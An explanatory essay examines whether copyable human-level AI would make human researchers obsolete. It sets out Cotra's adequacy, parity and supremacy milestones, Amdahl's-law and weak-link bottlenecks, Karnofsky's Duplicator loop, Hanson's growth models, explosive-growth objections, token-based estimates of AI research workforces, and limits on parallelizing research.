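# Would copyable human-level AI make human researchers obsolete?

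## What it would take for human researchers to be obsolete

In research, human-level AI means AI that can do what a capable human researcher does at a computer, at a similar or lower cost. A developer could train such an AI once and then run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a new human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Some forecasters conclude that machines would take over scientific and technological progress. Others, many of them economists, answer that experiments, equipment and institutions would still limit how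 fast it could go.

People in this dispute often conflate four claims: AI can do a researcher's tasks, copying makes such work abundant, progress then speeds up, and human researchers no longer add anything. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

AI might do every task in a researcher's job and still be scarce, because chips are finite and a copy costs money to run. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) says a machine must deliver more output per dollar than a person on a task to be used for it at all. Being able to do each task is also different from being able to do the whole job. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* recounts how the author tracked down faults in a software company's system, helped by years of experience with it. After its largest customer left, the same company took months to settle on a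 new strategy and then pursued it for years. A test made up of separate, well-specified tasks would capture little of this work.

Abundant research work does not necessarily speed up progress either. Calculation was once skilled human labour, and it is now almost free. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, estimates that machine computation has become about 10<sup>11</sup> times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Economics has not advanced nearly as fast as its calculations have sped up. Benjamin Jones, one of the three, remarks that inverting the matrix for a single large regression takes his computer a minute and would take him a lifetime by hand.

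Progress can also speed up enormously while people remain indispensable. The clearest example is farming, which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses to begin her definition of obsolescence.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what would happen to a field's output if nobody could work in it. In every major sector of the economy, the answer has always been that output would fall to zero. She identifies three milestones between that complete dependence on people and a field that operates without them.

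AI reaches *adequacy* when removing all the humans would no longer stop progress completely, because machines could make some progress alone, however slowly and badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise output.

Farm machinery has not reached even adequacy, since without people the harvest would be zero. Yet without the machines, Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to nearly 200% because humans and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. If output were the product of human input and machine input, for example, removing either would eliminate all of it. The sum can also fall far below 100%. If people and AI could each do nearly the whole job alone, losing one of them would reduce output only slightly.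 A laboratory's dependence on its AI tools is therefore not evidence that the tools could run the laboratory.

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now use computers alone. A human paired with an AI can avoid losing to a computer by deferring to the AI on every move, but then the human only adds expense.

Human researchers would be strictly obsolete only at supremacy. Cotra expects that at parity humans would probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks, and that removing them would do real damage. She sets the bar for "full automation" of AI research a little beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. In 2026 she thought that AI agents had probably not yet reached adequacy in AI research and would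 get stuck within weeks if left to themselves, though she would not have been shocked to learn otherwise. Adequacy may pass unnoticed, because a company has no reason to hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely cope.

### Research as production

How much copies could add depends on what else research needs. Economists treat research as production that turns labour, equipment, experiments and time into new knowledge. In Benjamin Jones's model, a project is a range of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and the results combine into a rate of progress. For a cancer drug, the tasks include identifying a mutation, determining a protein's structure, finding a compound that disrupts the disease process and testing it in cells, animals and people. An economist who uses US census records must get approval from the Census Bureau and access to a secure data centre before writing any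 code. Official statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. Much of the rest goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which reasoning cannot replace.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, by the turbulence researcher Duraisamy, sorts the things that slow science into five groups: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Copies of an AI researcher supply insight and routine labour directly. They can help plan an ocean voyage or a safety test, but someone or something still has to collect the samples and wear out the test parts. AI's effect also varies between stages of the same project. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts strong design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with the subtler help AI gives in choosing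 a question.

Even the labour that copies do supply buys less progress than it once did. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace stayed roughly steady for nearly half a century, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the added effort, which hardly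 affected growth, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

Countries have added many researchers in recent decades, a slower version of what copying AI would do. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that this expansion fits poorly with the usual economic prediction that more researchers bring more growth. A sudden jump in their number could still produce a burst of discoveries, but the workforce would have to keep growing to sustain the faster pace, and many copies working at once might duplicate one another's efforts.

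Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this finding in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They counted patents instead of growth and found that firms get more of them per unit of research than before. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity has also held fairly steady, while the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, which is open to doubt, Bloom and colleagues attribute too much of the slowdown to research, and extra researchers would be worth more than the 41-fold decline suggests. Forecasters of AI progress express the returns to research effort as a single number, r. When r is above 1, growth in research labour outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas.

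### The speed limit

The case against a large acceleration can be put in one line of algebra, which computer designers know as Amdahl's law. Let a project take one unit of time. AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor S and leaves the rest alone. The untouched work still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated work now takes f/S, so that

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As S grows without bound, f/S approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Improving the AI or running more copies cannot raise the speed-up above this limit.

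| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI did its share of the work instantly, a ten-year project would take five years at f = 0.5, one year at f = 0.9 and about five weeks at f = 0.99. Raising f from 0 to 0.9 increases the maximum speedup tenfold, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. At f = 0.5, an AI that works ten times as fast as a person delivers most of the benefit of an infinitely fast one. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of what slows pure mathematics and 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which gives maximum speedups of 10 times and about 1.4 times. These shares are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

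The formula's weak point is that it treats f as fixed, when people reorganise their work around whatever is slow. If analysis takes no time, a laboratory can learn more from each experiment, or simulate a hundred designs and build only one. Duraisamy concedes that the proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold.

Benjamin Jones's model includes one such adjustment, moving money between tasks. Suppose that AI instantly does the tasks that now absorb a third of a research budget. The simple formula gives a speed-up of 1.5, but Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory spends the freed third on the slow tasks. These then receive 1.5 times as much money and run 1.5 times as fast, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. By the same arithmetic, f = 0.9 gives a ceiling of 100 instead of 10. This large correction holds only where more money speeds up the work, as when a second microscope doubles the number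 of samples a laboratory can examine in a day. It does not apply to experiments that have to wait for mice to age.

People's share of research work can also rise, because new instruments create new jobs for the people who use them. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people's share of the important work stayed high.

### Weak links

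Amdahl's law is a special case of a general idea in economics. When tasks are substitutes, a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of another. When they are complements, as the steps of a research project usually are, the scarce ones limit the result. In an example from Jones, two equally important inputs both start at 1, and one then grows without bound. Their ordinary average also grows without bound, but their harmonic average, the kind in Amdahl's law, never exceeds 2. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found complements in every field, with the median field close to the harmonic case. The study compared teams made up of different people, so it is an assumption that machines combine with people in the same way.

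On that assumption, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks humans now do to produce a tenfold acceleration, however good it became at the others.

Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to whole economies through Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, people want only so much more of them, and spending shifts to services that are hard to improve. Growth then depends, in the chapter's words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In research, the same mechanism makes human work more valuable as other tasks become cheap, as long as some essential task still requires humans.

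The modelled effect on growth depends heavily on how long some research tasks still need people. If AI takes over a larger but fixed share of tasks, the work left to people limits overall progress, and under most assumptions the economy gets a one-time gain with no lasting change in its growth rate. If the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, the same number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently higher. If AI automates every task, the equations can produce growth that accelerates without limit.

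*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which presents the most recent version of the model, estimates that 87% of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken on a task that people still did in 1950. It projects annual growth of only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. Coey (2025) objects that such totals distract from the more important question of what AI does to each sector, since many sectors can change radically while overall growth stays slow. So mathematicians could become obsolete even in an economy that grows at 2% a year.

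A weak link also doesn't necessarily require a human. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those choices keep researchers employed until AI can make them equally well. Other limits would remain even if research were fully automated. Aghion and colleagues mention Carnot's theorem, which caps the efficiency of power plants, and the possibility that good ideas run out, since better researchers don't increase the number of ideas there are to find. Wheat needs a season to grow whoever designed the trial, so the seasons could still limit the pace of plant breeding after human breeders had nothing left to contribute.

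## The thought experiment of copying people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *The Duplicator* (2021) that a shortage of people has held back growth for the past few centuries. He works out what would happen if a machine could copy people. He borrows the machine, called the Duplicator, from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in and two identical people walk out. The copy has the original's skills and memories and can start work at once, whereas a biological clone starts life as a baby. Each copy costs something to make, but any number can be made.

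Some of the benefit would be immediate. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for. Other copies could retrain as physicists or computer scientists and work with the biologists. These gains might raise output only once, but Karnofsky makes the larger claim that copying would make growth itself accelerate.

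### Ideas, output and people

In standard growth models, output depends on labour, capital such as machines and energy supplies, and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. People contribute both labour and ideas that raise productivity. Everyone can use an idea at the same time, unlike a plough. A village that doubles its people, fields and ploughs should harvest twice as much with its old methods, and any new methods the extra people invent would increase the harvest further. The bigger harvest feeds more children, who grow up to have more ideas. Karnofsky writes this loop as more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas.

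Each round starts from a larger population, so growth accelerates. This changed with the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would reconnect output to population, because people could use output directly to make copies, without waiting two decades for a child to grow up.

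Karnofsky illustrates this with a small economy of 100 people who each produce one unit of resources a year. They can make one copy of a person for every 10 units, and the 100 people have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total. Karnofsky again gives productivity growth for that year as 5%, but the table below keeps ideas in proportion to people, as the loop requires, so 110 people have 5.5 ideas and raise productivity by 5.5%. In the fixed population, the same 100 people have five ideas every year and make no copies.

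| Year | Output, fixed population | People, with copying | Output per person, with copying | Total output, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 |
| 3 | 110 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 |
| 4 | 116 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 |
| 5 | 122 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 |
| 10 | 155 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 |
| 15 | 198 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 |

With copying, output grows by about 16% in the first year and 33% between years 9 and 10, and it nearly doubles between years 14 and 15. By year 20 it passes eight billion units, compared with 253 units for the fixed population.

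Copying without new ideas would give steady growth of 10% a year, with each person still producing one unit, while new ideas without copying would give a steady 5%. Growth accelerates when the two are combined, because better ideas shorten the time a copy takes to produce the 10 units used to make it. This takes ten years at first, but less than two by year 15.

The example assumes that people are the only input, that no two copies have the same idea, and that ideas never get harder to find. Karnofsky relaxes the last assumption in his illustrations, where early ideas double the harvest and later ones raise it by half. He argues that progress still speeds up as long as the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. He accepts that limited atoms and energy would eventually stop the process, but he thinks that before then the world economy could double every year or even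 every month, instead of every few decades.

### From copied people to PASTA

Since nobody has a Duplicator, Karnofsky replaces it with software in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He calls this software PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. It could be one system or a collection in which some AIs write papers, others check them for errors and others manage the work.

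The more familiar milestone is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every ability. Karnofsky avoids the term because he thinks the debate about it brings in unnecessary issues. An AI could lack many human abilities and still restart the loop if it could do research, including research into making better and cheaper copies of itself. In his view, computers had not restarted the loop by 2021 because people still had to do some of the steps, and the human population grows slowly.

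PASTA is narrower than general intelligence, but it requires more than human-level AI does, because it must also cover work away from the computer, such as handling samples and repairing equipment. A copy of Doudna made by the Duplicator could do this work herself, but a copy of an AI model would need a robot or a human assistant. By definition, PASTA leaves no research task that only humans can do, so the argument describes what would happen if human researchers were completely replaced. Whether AI that can do the computer work would soon be able to do the rest is a separate question.

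### Good, Hanson and Smith

The idea of machines that invent machines is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

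In Good's intelligence explosion, each generation of machines thinks better than the last, whereas Karnofsky's argument requires only more minds, each about as good as a person's. He says PASTA might also improve its own thinking, but he expects explosive progress even if it does not.

The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out much of the economics of copying in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposes that engineers learn to simulate a particular person's brain, cell by cell, before anyone understands intelligence well enough to program it. The resulting "upload" can be copied like any other software. Copies need no upbringing or training, so their number could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them. Hanson also explains that a lender could finance a copy's hardware and recover the money from its earnings.

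He noted that a large family of copies would think alike, which could put them at a disadvantage in work that depends on creativity, such as research. In the table above, a thousand people have ten times as many ideas as a hundred, but a thousand copies of one biologist might have far fewer ideas than a thousand different people.

In 1998 Hanson turned the argument into a growth model, at first under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and later as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In its simplest version, steady growth follows the formula

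growth = (a + L × n + C × p) / (1 − K − C)

Here a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. L, K and C are the weights of labour, other capital and computers in production. Hanson sets a at 1% and n at 1.5% a year, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35%. With weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. When machines can replace people, labour's weight moves to computers, so L falls to 0 and C rises to 0.27. The economy then grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

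Most of that jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give growth of 4.3% a year, no faster than before, even after machines had replaced all labour. Work that only people can do makes less difference. If it keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time rises from 18 months to 27. But Hanson's model multiplies its inputs, so plenty of one can always make up for a shortage of another. Benjamin Jones thinks research typically follows a harmonic average, in which a shortage of one input limits output however plentiful the others are.

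Hanson's other version is closer to Karnofsky's loop because in it technology improves with experience. In this version, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without end. Hanson based his conclusions on the simpler version to keep them conservative.

In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), the economist and blogger Noah Smith restates the case for AI agents that can work as autonomous researchers. He argues that chips and data centres now determine how many researchers there can be. Countries used to add researchers by sending more people to graduate school, but the most able people had often gone into research already. He cites Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that the expansion of US research lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. A developer can copy its best AI as often as it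 likes without lowering average ability.

Smith also stresses how long human training takes. Human scientists study for decades and then need more years to reach the frontier of a field, and by then many are past their most original age. AI can absorb the literature quickly, switch fields more easily than people can, and show human scientists where the open questions are. Hanson had already said that uploads would need no training, but each upload would start with only what one person had learned. Smith leaves open whether huge teams of agents can solve a single problem much faster, but they can at least work on many problems at once.

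### Whether history supports the loop

If ideas and population once drove each other upwards, growth should have accelerated over the long run, and by most estimates it did. Roodman (2026), first circulated in 2020, fits a model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) going back to at least 10,000 BCE. The model allows for random shocks, and most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range it predicts. If the pattern continued, world output would become infinite, with a median predicted date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a hint that the world economy is less stable than conventional theory suggests.

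Such projections have a poor record. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plainer account of his work, recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson's extrapolation from economic history gave a median date of about 2025 for a shift to an economy that doubles every year or two. World population growth has since slowed, and Hanson's date has passed without such a shift.

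The main difficulty is that growth stopped accelerating. A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 tested the idea that larger populations grow faster. The idea fitted estimates going back a million years, but failed for the last two centuries or so, once people stopped turning economic gains into more children. The commenter thinks this failure needs no explanation, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point.

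A colleague of Roodman's replies to this kind of objection in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If new ideas take more and more effort to find, a steadily growing population produces steady growth, which is roughly what has happened since 1880. In the same models, growth accelerates once extra output again leads to extra people. The last 140 years are therefore consistent with the loop, since they are what one would expect if the link from output to population were missing.

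The theory fits the evidence, but this is a weak test because its supporters knew about the slowdown when they built their models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, offer two further checks. World growth stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. And the fastest sustained growth on record, about 3% a year, is close to the fastest sustained population growth, as the theory predicts. They also acknowledge disputes about how reliable the ancient figures are, and a rival view that institutions such as property rights matter more. If institutions caused the Industrial Revolution, adding minds might not produce another.

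The historical record therefore makes the loop plausible but doesn't establish how strong it is. In that record, extra people could do physical work such as farming, building and repair, as well as come up with ideas.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, ask what would happen if AI could replace people in most or all economic tasks. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. They see three ways explosive growth could happen.

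Karnofsky's loop is one route to faster growth. Another needs no new ideas, only AI workers cheap enough to multiply quickly. Hardware equal to one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, based on a common estimate of the human brain's computing power. Investing a fifth of output would then be enough for 30% growth. If the brain's computing power is ten times higher, as some estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

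The remaining route is a one-time jump from automating most tasks. If people still did a tenth of tasks, and everyone moved to those tasks, output could rise a hundredfold under the kind of averaging that Benjamin Jones uses. This assumes practically unlimited AI labour, but in 2023 the world's chips could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The speed of the change also matters, because a hundredfold rise over 17 years is explosive by their definition, while the same rise over 50 years is growth of less than 10% a year.

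Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and give a rough chance that each would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but its industrial technology spread anyway | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and China's economy has grown by up to 15% in a year | 10–33% |
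| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks to go are the most valuable, so growth would surge near the end | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, and other tasks would have to be poor substitutes for those | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Later revisions of output figures show no consistent bias | 10–33% |
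| Research is harder than expected | Large numbers of cheap AI workers could raise output without better technology | 1–10% |
| Customers prefer human work | Output could still grow a thousandfold if people kept 5–10% of tasks | 1–10% |
| Computers and electricity did not accelerate growth | Neither turned labour into something that investment can multiply | 1–10% |
| Physical laws set limits | Energy use on Earth could still grow about a thousandfold | 1–10% |

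Several replies are weaker than these odds suggest. The English bans failed to keep machines from spreading abroad, but that is little evidence about whether a hospital or drug regulator can require human approval at home. The reply about slow automation depends on the last tasks eventually being automated. In the most pessimistic case considered for customers' preferences, people keep a quarter of tasks and output rises only eightfold. That counts as explosive growth if it takes less than eight years, but over thirty years it is about 7% a year.

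Even if each of the nine objections has only a small chance of preventing explosive growth, those chances add up. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are linked. If AI is good at solving problems, it should help with several obstacles at once, and if it is less useful than expected, several will limit growth at the same time. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low. They report that an earlier review, Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, put the chance at 30%.

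For research, the objection about other inputs matters most, and Erdil and Besiroglu give it a precise form. Let d measure how output responds when investment increases labour, machines and other inputs together. If d is 1, doubling them doubles output, and if d is 0.68, doubling them raises output by about 60%. Then growth accelerates when

r + d > 1

where r is the returns to research effort. From Bloom and colleagues' data they take an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so d has to be above 0.68. In Karnofsky's example people are the only input and investment can multiply them freely, so d is 1 and any positive r is enough. Current estimates for whole economies are well above 0.68, but land, energy or anything else that investment cannot increase would pull d down.

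Their equations also assume that research spending produces ideas without delay, so they leave out experiments that more money can't speed up. Inside an AI company, the condition depends on whether the company can add hardware. If its stock of chips is fixed, better software can still make the AI researchers more productive, but investment adds nothing, so d is zero and r alone must exceed 1.

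## Twenty million AI researchers in one company's data centres

The number of AI researchers a company can have depends on how many copies its chips can run at once. Chan and colleagues calculate this in tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Models also reason in tokens before they answer, so a token count includes their thinking as well as their finished work.

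By their estimate, OpenAI alone can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, or ten trillion, on the chips it uses to run its models. They take the length of a researcher's working day from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The workforce is then

10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day / (5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> researchers

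or twenty million. Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

### What a token is worth

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimates OpenAI's daily token output, first from its computing capacity and then from usage. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for some 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent about four billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers who build on the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens, near the low end of the range. Epoch AI's final estimate is 19 trillion.

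The conversion from tokens to people is much less certain. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or 30,000 an hour. But GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person one hour.

| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per day of work | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
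| Models' output on AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5's output on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain | – | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combines its estimates from human thought and from software tasks into a central figure of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. An estimate based on the brain's computing power is far lower, because a model uses far fewer operations than a brain. At 500,000 tokens a day, GPT-5 would do a researcher's thinking with at most about 1% of the operations a brain uses. If expert research needs anything close to a brain's computing power, twenty million is much too high.

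Chan and colleagues say their figure holds only if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. If it took 100 times as much computing, the same chips would support 200,000 researchers, still many times more than any AI company employs. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a summary of their study on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. At that rate, a 100-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than two years. However, they measured the cost of matching an earlier model, and the newest and best model can still be expensive.

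The assumption that tokens measure completed work is harder to defend. The benchmark figure counts what models wrote during runs of up to eight hours, whether or not they achieved what a person would have in that time. If a model cannot do some step of a project, it cannot finish the project, however many tokens it generates. Chan and colleagues themselves remark that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

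The calculation also counts every chip on which OpenAI runs models, though most of these chips presumably serve paying customers. Only the companies know how much of this capacity goes to research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list this share among the figures they would most like AI companies to publish. But the stock of chips keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates on its *Our latest work* page that spending on computing is rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

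### The 100,000-fold workforce

*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, estimated how many tasks a model could work on at once using the chips that trained it. It appeared on Planned Obsolescence, the blog Cotra shares with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If that took four months, the chips performed 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. GPT-4 needs about 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce a token, so the same chips could produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

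The post then assumes that each new generation has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ten times as much training data. Training would therefore take 100 times as much computing power, but running the model would take only ten times as much, so a company that has trained it could run ten times as many copies as before. That gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. If GPT-6 were as good as the average OpenAI researcher, and each token were equivalent to a tenth of a second of that researcher's thought, a staff of 300 would grow 100,000-fold.

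Ten tokens a second for eight hours is 288,000 tokens, close to the figures in the table. So the two estimates both come to tens of millions partly because they convert tokens into thought at similar rates. The multiplier is smaller today because the companies have hired more researchers. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, twenty million AI researchers would be a 10,000-fold increase. GPT-6 now exists but falls short of what the post supposed. Chan and colleagues report that it fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

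The post argues that the larger workforce could take AI from expert level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. That follows only if the extra researchers greatly speed up progress.

### Whether the copies add up

Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one. Two research teams that do identical work make one discovery, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds on this difference. Extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", and in his model

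effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelization technology)

Standard growth models already allow for diminishing returns, but they assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are. Suppose that proportion is 50%. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million takes a little over 13 doublings, so progress becomes about 220 times as fast. If existing tools can keep only 64,000 researchers usefully busy, the workforce stops being useful after five doublings and progress becomes 7.6 times as fast. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

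Part of the limit comes from steps that must happen in sequence. Trammell gives the example of raising productivity at a robot factory. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results. A training run is also sequential, since each step starts from the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends the point to computing in general, where only some problems can be split efficiently among many processors.

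The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Better tools can raise this limit, and AI researchers can help build them, so in Trammell's argument the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, it never matters. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

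Trammell thinks an explosion is still likely and doesn't claim to know how fast the limit rises. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train faster, and the same amount of time to work on it. His paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, quoted in the forum post *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, also suggests studying the history of such improvements. A large team could have found them all at once if each worked independently of the others, but if they depended on one another, someone probably had to find them in order.

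Some experiments come close to what he asks for. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave between one and 1,024 copies of the same OpenAI model six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, the rebuilt version passed 33.9% of the tests with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The first seven doublings in the number of agents added 17 percentage points and the next three added four. The last tests may simply be harder to pass, so the time taken is a cleaner measure. Eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check and 128 agents at the 30-minute check, so 16 times as many agents were about three times as fast.

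A thousand agents also use far more computing power than one. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) kept total tokens fixed and varied the number of agents from one to 15. The best number was one, three or seven, depending on the software task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents in parallel raised the best score on a programming-contest problem by 21%, but did no better than a single agent on an automated AI research task.

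These teams are small, but larger ones have done well on some problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that about ten thousand agents working at the same time produced OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The estimated twenty million is 2,000 times that number, and nobody has observed how a workforce of that size would perform.

### Shared blind spots, and the replies

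Hanson's worry that copies would think alike applies to checking work as well as to inventing things. Suppose a reviewer misses one subtle error in five. Five reviewers who err independently will all miss a given error about once in 3,000 cases, while five copies that err for the same reason will all miss it once in five. A company that replaced all its staff with copies of its best engineer would have that engineer's skill in every job, but nobody to catch the errors that engineer habitually overlooks.

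Trammell calls this a severe limitation of today's models. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Copies of a model do vary somewhat, because chance and their earlier work lead them in different directions. In one of Zhan and colleagues' runs, several copies of one model approved a faulty change to a program, then withdrew their approval after another copy found a case where the change failed.

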